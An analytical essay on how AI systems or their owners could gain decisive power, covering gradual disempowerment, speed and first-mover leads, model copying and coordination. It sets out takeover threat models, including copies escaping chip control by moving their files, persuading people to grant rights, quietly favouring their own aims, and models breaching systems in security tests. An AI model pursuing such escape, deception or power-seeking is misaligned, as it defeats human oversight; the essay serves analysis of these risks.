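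In November 2026 AI leaders argued publicly about how much decision-making to hand to AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

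That distinction is clear for a single car, but many small delegations could add up to something like government. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could permanently lose control of their societies in this way, without any AI system trying to seize power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Another reason is that none of these systems can run without human work.
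2. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work, competition pushes firms and governments to use it. Those that insist on human supervision fall behind.
3. People then lose much of their leverage. A strike achieves little if machines can do the work, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want.
4. Losses in one area weaken people's defences in others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion.
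5. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect what happens to them.

People might still grow richer for a while as their share of economic decisions shrank. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy until they could not afford necessities. Either way, humans would lose power, perhaps without any AI system ever giving them orders.

Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American output had stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. A different measure, employees' pay and benefits, made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (2026) that 2026 could be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The fall is consistent with the argument, but it may have other causes, and wages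 are still by far the largest source of income for most households.

Jedlička objects that these scenarios include the processes that would make things worse but leave out those that would slow them down, such as people noticing what is happening, disagreeing about it, forming movements and changing laws. He thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology itself does. His objection is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Each firm gains by delegating even if all would prefer that none did, which is the same collective action problem that the villagers of East had with their guards. Laws can solve such problems, but only if people pass them while they still have the leverage.

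### Wages, rights and trust

Grace gives several reasons to expect AI systems to gain power slowly, if at all. They can't vote, and they generally own no property and earn no wages. There is little reason to pay a trained system, since it doesn't need pay to motivate it as people do. Without legal rights, AI systems would also be at a disadvantage in trade and politics.

Distrust is another obstacle. Nobody can reliably check what an AI system values, so employing one is a risk even when its values are good. Grace therefore expects that where trust matters, people will often prefer a human with AI tools to an AI agent that is only slightly better.

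How strong this obstacle is depends on who would bear the loss. Suppose that a firm could save £100,000 a year by letting an AI system choose its suppliers, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the system will cost it £5 million. The expected loss is

0.01 × £5,000,000 = £50,000

so the firm delegates, even though it doesn't fully trust the system. If a failure would also cost other people £10 million, the expected loss to everyone is £150,000 and delegating is a mistake, but not one that the firm pays for. Distrust protects people best when those who delegate would suffer most of the harm. AI companies already let agents write most of their code without being able to verify the agents' values, so distrust has not prevented delegation on a large scale.

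Grace also describes how persuasion could remove the other obstacles. AI systems that spoke movingly might convince people that AIs were an oppressed minority and deserved rights, and people might then willingly give them power. The experiments on persuasion make this more plausible than when Grace wrote in 2022, though supporting rights for a machine would be a much bigger commitment than signing a petition.

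An AI system also does not need legal standing to influence people who have it. It could not have held Stalin's post of General Secretary, but it could have done much of the Secretariat's work by drawing up lists of candidates for a human to approve. To build a following as Stalin did, it would need to favour its own aims consistently across many appointments without its employers noticing. If they noticed, they could stop using it, provided they still had people who could do the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace, so such people may become scarce even before AI does the job better.

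## Speed, and whether an early lead lasts

AI systems have out-argued champion debaters largely by writing more in the time available. Many forecasts of AI's power also rely on speed, but "speed" can mean three different things.

Acting sooner than a rival decides a contest when the first to arrive takes the whole prize and the loser gets no second chance. Thinking faster, or doing more reasoning per hour, matters most when thinking is the slowest part of the work. Improving faster means gaining ability or wealth at a higher rate over months or years. This brings power over others only if the leader gets far enough ahead before rivals copy or stop it.

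### When thinking is the slowest step

Suppose that an engineering project takes 100 days. The engineers spend 40 of them thinking and 60 waiting for parts, building and testing. An AI system that thinks 100 times as fast cuts the 40 days to 0.4, but the other 60 days remain, so the project takes 60.4 days:

100 / 60.4 ≈ 1.66

Thinking has become 100 times faster and the project only 1.66 times faster. Even a system that thought infinitely fast would only reach 100 / 60 ≈ 1.67. The general formula is Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl. If thinking takes up a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, then

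speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the time spent thinking | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 99 |
| 100% | 100 | 10,000 |

Proving a theorem belongs near the bottom of the table, and testing a drug on patients belongs near the top. A plot that depends on human helpers also belongs near the top, because the helpers need time to sleep, travel and decide.

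In the formula, faster thinking leaves the rest of the work unchanged, which may be too pessimistic. With time for 100 times as much thought, the system might find a design that needs half as much building and testing, which would cut the project to 30.4 days, a speed-up of 3.3. Soares and Grace disagree about how far thought can replace experiments, which in this example means how many of the 60 days a better thinker could avoid.

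### France in 1940 and the Soviet Union in 1941

In war, acting sooner can prevent an enemy from using forces it already has. When Germany attacked France and the Low Countries on 10 May 1940, each side had roughly 140 divisions. The Allies had more tanks and artillery, while Germany had more aircraft ready to fight. German troops crossed the river Meuse at Sedan on 13 May. A week later their tanks reached the Channel coast, some 240 kilometres away, and cut off the best Allied armies in Belgium. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

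German tanks had radios, and German commanders rode near the front and could change plans within hours. The French supreme commander, Maurice Gamelin, had no radio at his headquarters. At Sedan the French planned to counterattack on the night after the Germans crossed the river, but they set off only the next morning, when German tanks were already crossing.

The fast attack succeeded partly because of French mistakes. Gamelin had sent the army that could have served as his reserve towards the Netherlands, at the far end of the line, so he had few troops left to close the gap. A slower attack might also have beaten an army so badly placed, but it would have given Gamelin time to move his troops.

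In June 1941 Germany invaded the Soviet Union with much the same methods. The first victories were even bigger, and by the end of the year the Germans had taken more than three million prisoners. But the Soviet Union kept raising new armies. Franz Halder, chief of the German army's general staff, wrote in his diary in August that the Germans had expected about 200 enemy divisions and had already counted 360. Moscow was about 1,000 kilometres from the border, and German tanks outran their supplies, which came on worn-out lorries and on railways that engineers first had to convert from the wider Soviet gauge. In December Soviet forces counterattacked outside Moscow and drove the Germans back.

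The historian Karl-Heinz Frieser argues in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* that German commanders largely improvised their success in France and then mistook it for a method they could repeat. Comparing France with the Soviet Union doesn't isolate the effect of distance and time, because the two campaigns differed in other ways too. For example, German atrocities gave Soviet citizens strong reasons to fight on. Still, Germany's early lead won the war against France because France lost its best armies in a few weeks and had no time to replace them. The Soviet Union lost far more soldiers but had room to retreat and months to rebuild.

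### Races for two pounds

Stock markets have purer contests of speed, because the competitors all know what the prize is and differ mainly in when their messages arrive. If the price of American share futures jumps in Chicago, related investments elsewhere are briefly on sale at their old prices. Fast traders rush to buy them while the sellers rush to cancel their offers. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

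Ordinary market records leave out failed attempts to trade, so researchers could not see who had lost a race, or whether there had been one. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, solved this by obtaining all the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange for nine weeks in 2015, including the exchange's replies to traders who were too late. The figures below are for the FTSE 100, the 100 largest British companies on the exchange, except the figures for the six firms, which cover all the races in the study.

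| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in an average company's shares | 537, or about one a minute |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Average prize | about £2 |
| Share of trading volume that took place in races | 22% |
| Races won by the six most active firms | 82% |
| Races lost by the same six firms | 87% |

At £2 a race, 537 races a day in each of 100 companies' shares add up to about £107,000. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. But no single race is decisive, because the next one starts about a minute later. Luck also plays a part. In about 4 per cent of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's but was processed first because of random delays in the exchange's computers.

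A trader who stops getting faster soon starts to lose. An earlier study by the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim, summarized by the Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank, examined price gaps between two investments that follow the same American share index. A typical gap lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and only 7 in 2011. The gaps remained as profitable as before, so firms kept paying for microwave links and for space next to the exchanges, mostly to keep up with one another.

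The fast firms do have a lasting advantage over slower traders. The six most active firms took about 80 per cent of the offers accepted in the London races but had made only 42 per cent of them. Much of their gain therefore came from traders outside the group. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17 per cent.

Exchanges could end speed races between trading firms by collecting orders for a moment and processing them together instead of one at a time. The fast firms' income depends on a rule that exchanges and regulators can change, and it is more like a small toll than power over others.

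### Why pioneers lose

A new technology takes much longer to pay off than a share trade, so rivals have more time to catch up. In a 1986 paper, the economist David Teece explained why so many inventors lose out. His main example in a revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, is the CT scanner, which uses X-rays to produce cross-sectional images of the body.

Godfrey Hounsfield developed the CT scanner at EMI, a British company that made records and electronics, and EMI brought it to the United States in 1973. Hospitals were not used to such complicated machines and needed training and repairs, which EMI was badly prepared to provide. Competitors could take a scanner apart and copy its main features. Two of them, General Electric and Technicare, already sold medical equipment and had a reputation for good service. General Electric began taking orders in 1976. By 1978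 Technicare was selling more scanners than EMI, and General Electric soon overtook both. In 1979 Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to sell itself to another company.

Training, repairs and a trusted name were complementary assets, things that an advantage needs before it pays. On Teece's account, the outcome depends on who has these assets and on how easily others can copy the invention:

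| | The inventor has the complementary assets | Other firms have them |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to copy | The inventor profits | The inventor has time to build or buy them |
| Easy to copy | The inventor can still profit | Imitators or the owners of the assets usually profit |

A company with these assets can succeed without an invention, as IBM did with its 1981 personal computer. The machine used ordinary technology, but IBM had a famous name and access to shops, and it published enough technical detail for other companies to write software. By the end of 1984 it had shipped more than 500,000 of the machines, while MITS, which had introduced the first personal computer, had faded away. IBM's lead then shrank as other firms built compatible machines.

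Teece chose these cases to illustrate a theory, so they can't show how often pioneers lose. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis traced the history of 50 kinds of product in *Pioneer Advantage* (1993) and found that almost half of the pioneers had failed. Earlier studies had made pioneers look more successful, partly because they surveyed only companies that still existed.

In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery list ways the first company in a market can stay ahead. It can learn from experience or patent what it knows, buy up scarce inputs and good locations, or gain customers who would find it hard to switch. Followers have advantages too, since they can copy what worked, avoid what didn't and wait until it is clear what customers want. AI developers can try to buy up chips and electricity, which are in short supply, but it is harder for them to keep their knowledge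 from rivals.

States also lose leads in technologies they invented. Britain built the first aircraft carriers with full-length flight decks, but by 1941 the United States and Japan were using carriers more effectively. Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that adopting a major military innovation takes money and a willingness to reorganise, and that a state with both can overtake the inventor.

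Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Germany led the United States in some of the most advanced industries of the late nineteenth century, such as chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial power. In Ding's view, this was because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers, who spread new machinery through many industries. If AI follows the same pattern, the country that uses it most widely may gain more than the country with the best model. But a technology takes decades to spread this way, and rivals might not have that long if the leader's AI is powerful enough.

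### How many months ahead?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough measure of how long a lead in AI lasts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) defines their lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on the same index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached in early September. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

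Other tests give longer gaps. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI, tested the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the same model matched one five months older on hacking tasks. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives an overall gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. For hacking and related skills, it gives a gap of six to seven months in October 2026.

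The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the longer gap is probably closer to the truth.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model whose release in January 2025 caused a sensation. But they think newer open models such as Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue.

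All these figures compare publicly available models. The leading companies have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead may be longer than any of the tests suggest.

### How followers keep up

A follower can catch up through distillation, which means sending the leading model many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. This takes surprisingly little text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

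Followers need such savings because they have far fewer chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, combined. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a follower match the results of several times as much computing power, but probably not ten times as much.

In distillation, smaller student models lose more of the teacher's ability. On a set of very hard science questions, the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, scored 71.5 per cent. Its students scored 62.1 per cent with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 49.1 per cent with 7 billion and 33.8 per cent with 1.5 billion. Distillation helps a follower catch up with the leader more than it helps it overtake, because the student learns from answers that the teacher can already give. The leader can slow this process by keeping its best model private.

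Ideas spread too, through published papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length, several rivals released their own within months. But a follower that learns a new method still has to train its own model, which might take three months, and the leader makes further progress in the meantime.

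Copying also goes in both directions. In *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, Hsiao (2026) describes prominent American developers that build products on Chinese open models. Governments and companies can restrict copying. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reports that limits on chips and distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

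If the leader in AI slowed down, how soon a follower caught up would depend on how much of the follower's progress relied on the leader, as well as on the present gap. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, talent and data, and those that depend on the United States through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage. Suppose a follower is six months behind when the leader stops. If the follower could keep up its pace alone, it would draw level in six months. If half its progress had come from copying the leader's new models, it would need about a year.

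### Could a short lead become decisive?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, set out the reasoning of people who expect the first developer of sufficiently advanced AI to gain one:

1. AI systems take over the work of improving AI, so progress no longer depends on the speed of human researchers.
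2. The developer with the best systems now improves fastest, and its lead grows until nobody can catch up.
3. It uses the systems to invent and build weapons, such as vast swarms of drones, defences against nuclear missiles, or cyberattacks that stop an enemy from striking back.
4. It can then disarm its rivals at little cost, or threaten to, and shut down their AI projects.

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner concludes that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose that an AI system's ability, however one measures it, doubles at regular intervals, and that a rival follows the same path three months later. The leader's advantage at any moment is then

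2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Ability doubles every | A three-month leader is ahead by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 8 |
| 1 week | about 8,000 |

The same three-month lead could therefore be overwhelming at one pace of progress and hardly matter at another. Raschka and others measure the gaps in days, but we can't tell from those figures how much a lead will matter unless we also know how fast AI will be improving at the time.

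Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that anyone could get far enough ahead to dominate their rivals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) They divide AI progress into levels. Someone with level 30 AI might dominate a rival at level 15, but would not necessarily dominate one at level 29, and rivals have several ways to stay close. They can train their own models on the outputs of the leader's model, or steal the model outright. Experts generally place AI companies' security at two or three on a common five-point scale, where five is enough to keep out the most determined state. A state that feared domination could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

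Theft and sabotage have limits. A thief needs enough chips to run the stolen model and enough skill to improve it, and AI systems may improve security by finding and fixing weaknesses. An attack on a data centre could start a war, so a government might hesitate until it was too late. Rivals are more likely to act too late if the lead is kept secret.

The weaker part of the argument for a decisive lead is the step from better AI to better weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think it rather unlikely that a state could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance, because military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Designing a drone is mostly thinking, but making a million takes factories, metal and motors. If thinking accounts for 40 per cent of the time it takes to equip an army, then even 10,000-fold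 faster thought would cut that time by at most 40 per cent, and a three-month lead would end long before the weapons were ready. AI-run factories could eventually shorten the rest, but they would have to be built first.

The developer of the best AI might also end up like EMI. A software company has no army or missile factories, and it depends on a government that could take control of its data centres. A state with a slightly worse model but many more drones and factories might gain more power from AI than the company with the best model.

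Hacking is the main exception, because it needs hardly any physical equipment. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models in such skills, but an attack only had to be ready before the update reached users.

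A very rapid rise in ability would also be harder for the leading developer to control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the faster AI systems improve one another, the less time people have to check what the new ones will do. A company or state could win the race and then lose control of its system, leaving no human with the advantage.

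## Copying and weight of numbers

A developer with a lead in AI can quickly turn one good system into thousands of workers. Making a copy takes about as long as loading the files onto another computer, and the copy starts with everything the original has learned. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, call this lossless replication.

A developer can also save a system in the middle of a task, switch it off for a month and resume it from the same point. If the system makes a mistake, the developer can go back to the saved version, or start ten copies from it and keep the best result. Copies can also pool what they learn. When many copies train at once, a computer can average the adjustments calculated from each copy's experience and apply the result to all of them. Recordings of past work are useful for training too, but less so when they leave out what a copy knew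 when it acted.

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that AI systems have over brains:

| Advantage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds |
| Processing speed | Thinking faster, or along many lines at once |
| Working memory and memorisation | Keeping far more in mind than a person can |
| Independence from any one machine | Moving to a better computer, perhaps even while running |
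| Lossless replication | Copying, saving and restoring a system with all its memories |
| Sharing experience | Training every copy on what any of them has seen |

Each of these grows with computing power. People get faster computers too, but their own brains stay the same, so Genewein and colleagues expect the gap to widen. They estimate that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, that companies spend 2.5 times as much on it, and that better methods get the same results from a third of it:

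1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold growth a year. Ten years at that pace would multiply effective computing power by ten billion, enough to run ten billion copies for each one running today, more than there are people. Spending may not keep growing so fast, but even if it stayed flat, they expect the cost of a fixed amount of AI work to fall by a factor of four a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. More advanced systems may need much more computing power per copy, which would slow the growth in the number of copies.

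### Lanchester's square law

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much numbers should be worth in a gunfight. Suppose that X soldiers fight Y soldiers. Each soldier on the first side puts p enemies out of action per hour, and each soldier on the second side puts q out of action. The two sides then shrink at these rates:

dX/dt = −qY

dY/dt = −pX

Both pX² and qY² therefore shrink at the rate 2pqXY, so the difference between them stays constant during the battle. This means an army's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers.

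If 1,000 soldiers fight 500 of equal quality until one side has nobody left, the larger side ends with

√(1,000² − 500²) = √750,000 ≈ 866

Under Lanchester's square law, a force of 1,000 fighting 500 equally effective soldiers destroys the whole enemy force and loses only 134 of its own. The larger force has twice as many guns, and the enemy has to spread its fire over twice as many targets. For a draw, q × 500² must equal p × 1,000², where q and p are the effectiveness of each soldier on the smaller and larger sides. Each soldier on the smaller side would therefore have to be four times as effective.

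The larger side gets this benefit only if its soldiers can fight at the same time. Suppose an army of 1,000 arrives in two halves to fight another army of 1,000. The undivided army has 866 soldiers left after beating the first half and 707 after beating the second.

Lanchester assumed that every soldier can hit any enemy, finds a new target as soon as one falls, and never hides, retreats or runs out of ammunition. Where soldiers can fight only one opponent at a time, as in a narrow pass, he proposed a linear law, in which strength is quality multiplied by numbers. Under that law, the larger side would have 500 soldiers left, and the smaller side would need only twice the quality to draw.

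Real battles often don't fit the square law. In 1954 Joseph Engel showed that the law closely matched the daily number of American troops in the battle of Iwo Jima, but he estimated p and q from the same battle and had no daily figures for the Japanese. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes (2004) tested the square law, the linear law and a third version on daily records from two much larger battles, Kursk in 1943 and the Ardennes in 1944–45. None of the three fitted particularly well or was consistently better than the others.

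The square law also predicts that doubling an army's size will halve its casualties relative to the enemy's. Biddle and Long found no detectable effect of relative numbers on that ratio. Commanders may send more troops where they expect the hardest fighting, which could hide an effect. But modern armies also train soldiers to use cover and spread out, so the enemy can't hit everyone. The square law reasonably explains why numbers can matter more than quality, but it is a poor basis for predicting what a given number of AI copies could do.

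### Firms that copy themselves

Chains and franchises come closest to copying a way of working exactly. In *Replication as Strategy* (2001), the economist Sidney Winter and the management scholar Gabriel Szulanski argue that the hard part is finding out what to copy. A successful restaurant has hundreds of features, and its founders don't know which make it succeed. The company learns this only by opening more restaurants and seeing which do well.

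Copying everything first and experimenting later is often safer. Under Intel's "Copy Exactly!" policy for its chip factories, engineers reproduce the equipment and settings of a working plant even when they can't explain why a detail matters. Szulanski and Robert Jensen studied a foreign licensee of Mail Boxes Etc., an American chain of postal and business service shops. The licensee's network grew slowly when it adapted the format to local conditions from the start, and very quickly once it followed the original closely. The study covers only one firm, and the result would have been the opposite if the format had sold poorly abroad.

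AI developers avoid this problem because copying a model's files also copies the skills that nobody understands. But a new copy starts without information about the particular office or factory where it will work, just as a new restaurant opens without knowledge of its town.

Chains also run out of places to expand. Each new shop needs a site, money and staff, and may take customers from the chain's other shops. In 2008 Starbucks announced it would close 600 shops in the United States and about three-quarters of its shops in Australia. A franchise owner who cuts corners keeps the savings, while the whole chain shares the damage to its name. And when a company writes down its format for its managers, the format becomes easier for rivals to copy.

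McDonald's has more than 40,000 restaurants, which help it sell more food and give it a lot of bargaining power over its suppliers, but it can't make anyone eat there. Copying multiplies whatever the original can do, so a thousand copies of a loyal soldier could control a town.

### Copies that trust one another

Carl Shulman, then a researcher at the institute that became MIRI, explored the second possibility in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He was writing about computer emulations of human brains, but most of his argument also applies to AI systems. It runs roughly as follows:

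1. Distrust makes human groups weaker. Workers shirk, soldiers desert and bodyguards stage coups, so leaders spend heavily on supervision.
2. Someone who has one loyal and capable mind in software can copy it, which produces a whole workforce with the same aims.
3. The owner can test copies by tempting them in simulations, then use only a version that stays loyal.
4. If copies later begin to change, the owner can restore them to the version that passed the tests.
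5. Copies that care more about their shared aims than about their own survival will accept deletion when their work is done, because the others will carry on.
6. Groups like this outcompete less united ones, so they spread.

Shulman calls these groups superorganisms. He thinks they could help to solve global coordination problems, but could also override what humans want.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, added an argument about numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. For example, suppose that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ a second:

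10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 320 million years of work

Karnofsky argues that if these copies all wanted to defeat humanity, they could be dangerous without any of them being a genius. They could earn or steal money, recruit human allies and set up computers that people could not easily reach.

A human who controlled such a workforce would be dangerous too. A chief with 60 guards loses power if enough of them refuse to obey, which limits what rulers can order. Copies trained to obey would remove that limit, so a ruler might need consent only from the people who run the computers.

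### Do copies want the same thing?

Copies with identical aims can still be rivals. If a firm tells each copy of a sales agent to maximise its own sales, the copies will compete for the same customers. Copies will work together, and so avoid the collective action problem, only if they all aim for a shared result, such as higher total sales for the firm.

Conflicting instructions can also set copies against one another, as they did in Anthropic's experiment with three agents rewriting the same program.

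Shared aims don't guarantee cooperation either. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, agents were all instructed to maximise their group's revenue and could help one another without losing anything. Those running on OpenAI's o3 still achieved only 17 per cent of the best possible result, while those on the weaker o3-mini achieved 50 per cent. Several of the more capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. A small reward for sharing greatly improved their cooperation, so developers may be able to fix this fairly easily. Shulman's argument concerns an owner who keeps testing and selecting until the copies cooperate, which nobody did in this study.

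Copies also drift apart as they work. After a year, a copy working in a shipping company and one working in a hospital will have different memories and may disagree about what matters. Restoring both to their original state would make them identical again, but it would erase what they had learned. A copy must also be able to tell whether another system is an unaltered copy, because an enemy could send it an impostor.

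Even if every copy starts with the same preferences, a large group may not act on them. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with a game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Two agents from a group each choose one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Then other pairs play, and each agent remembers its last five rounds. The agents know nothing about the wider group, but nearly every group eventually settles on one word.

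Flint and colleagues tested four models on 11 pairs of words, using copies of a single model in each group. Groups sometimes exaggerated a preference that individual agents already had. Others developed a preference the individuals lacked, or settled on the word the individuals liked less. For example, single agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

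Larger groups were more predictable. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", this is how often groups agreed on "African":

| Agents in the group | Share of groups that chose "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Flint and colleagues studied such large groups by measuring how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible set of memories, then using these probabilities in a simulation.

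Choosing between two words is much simpler than choosing whether to obey an order, and the models were old by late 2026. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a million copies will behave like the one a developer tested. They also suggest that developers could predict some of what a large group will do by testing groups of different sizes.

### The same mistake everywhere

Identical copies tend to make identical mistakes. Suppose that a guard misses one intruder in ten. If three guards make their mistakes independently, an intruder gets past all of them with a probability of

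0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If three guards are copies with the same blind spot, the probability that all three fail can be as high as 0.1, the same as for one guard, so the other two add no protection. An enemy who finds a trick that works on one copy can also use it on the rest.

Copies of the same software already fail together. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at airlines and hospitals. Human soldiers also desert or make foolish mistakes, but rarely all at the same time.

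Developers can reduce the problem by giving copies different training or instructions, though this reduces the unity that, in Shulman's argument, makes copies trustworthy. Sameness also helps an overseer, who can test one copy thousands of times, resetting it after each test so that it remembers none of them, and can correct a fault in every copy at once.

### Who controls the chips?

A copy needs a computer to do any work. If a company has enough chips for a million copies and starts another million, each will run at half the speed. Karnofsky's estimate also depends on how much computing a useful copy needs. If each one needed a thousand times as much as in the example above, the same computers would run about 320,000 copies for a year, which is closer to the workforce of a very large company than to the population of a large country.

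The owner of the chips can also decide what the copies work on and switch them off. In this respect, AI copies are less independent than even the poorest human workers, who can walk out. To escape this control, an AI system would have to send its files to other computers, get enough of the right chips to run them, and pay for electricity or steal it without anyone noticing.

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real computer systems that they were not supposed to enter. Most got in by basic means, such as exposed passwords or keys. A model that gets into another system has taken only the first step towards running copies of itself there, but the tests show that developers don't always keep their models contained.

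No single owner can switch off open-weight models, and anyone with suitable computers can run as many copies as those computers allow. Defenders can run copies too, which makes it hard for one group to be the only one with a large number of them.

### When more agents stop helping

More copies can finish a job faster only if they can divide it. Amdahl's law limits the gain from copying, as it does the gain from faster thinking. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, no number of copies can finish it more than ten times as fast as one copy could.

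Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared single agents with teams of up to four. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models. A team got the same total computing budget as a single agent, so it could not do better just by using more. Some teams had a coordinator that assigned the work, some had agents discuss the work among themselves, and some did both. In the rest, the agents worked separately and their answers were joined at the end.

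The study's preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), gives average success rates for six kinds of task:

| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Tasks at a computer's command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |
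| Making objects in the game *Minecraft* | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. But making an object in *Minecraft* takes a few steps that must happen in order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object, while teams split these steps into separate jobs and used up their budget on messages. Agents that worked separately did worst on most tasks, because they repeated one another's errors and nobody corrected them.

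Extra agents rarely helped once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. Kim and colleagues checked this threshold on two sets of tasks, and in 94 per cent of cases it correctly predicted whether a team would do better than a single agent. They call it a practical rule and don't claim it holds everywhere. The office tasks are a small exception, since one agent managed 63 per cent of them and the best kind of team still did slightly better.

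Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also reports that two models writing code together did worse than one alone. AI teamwork may improve quickly, though. Kim and colleagues used models no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic's later Mythos 5 was much better than older models at sharing information.

The equal budgets also limit what the experiment can show about weight of numbers. The experiment tested how best to spend a fixed amount of computing on one task. But an owner with a million copies can give each a different task, and then the copies hardly need to coordinate.

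### AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026

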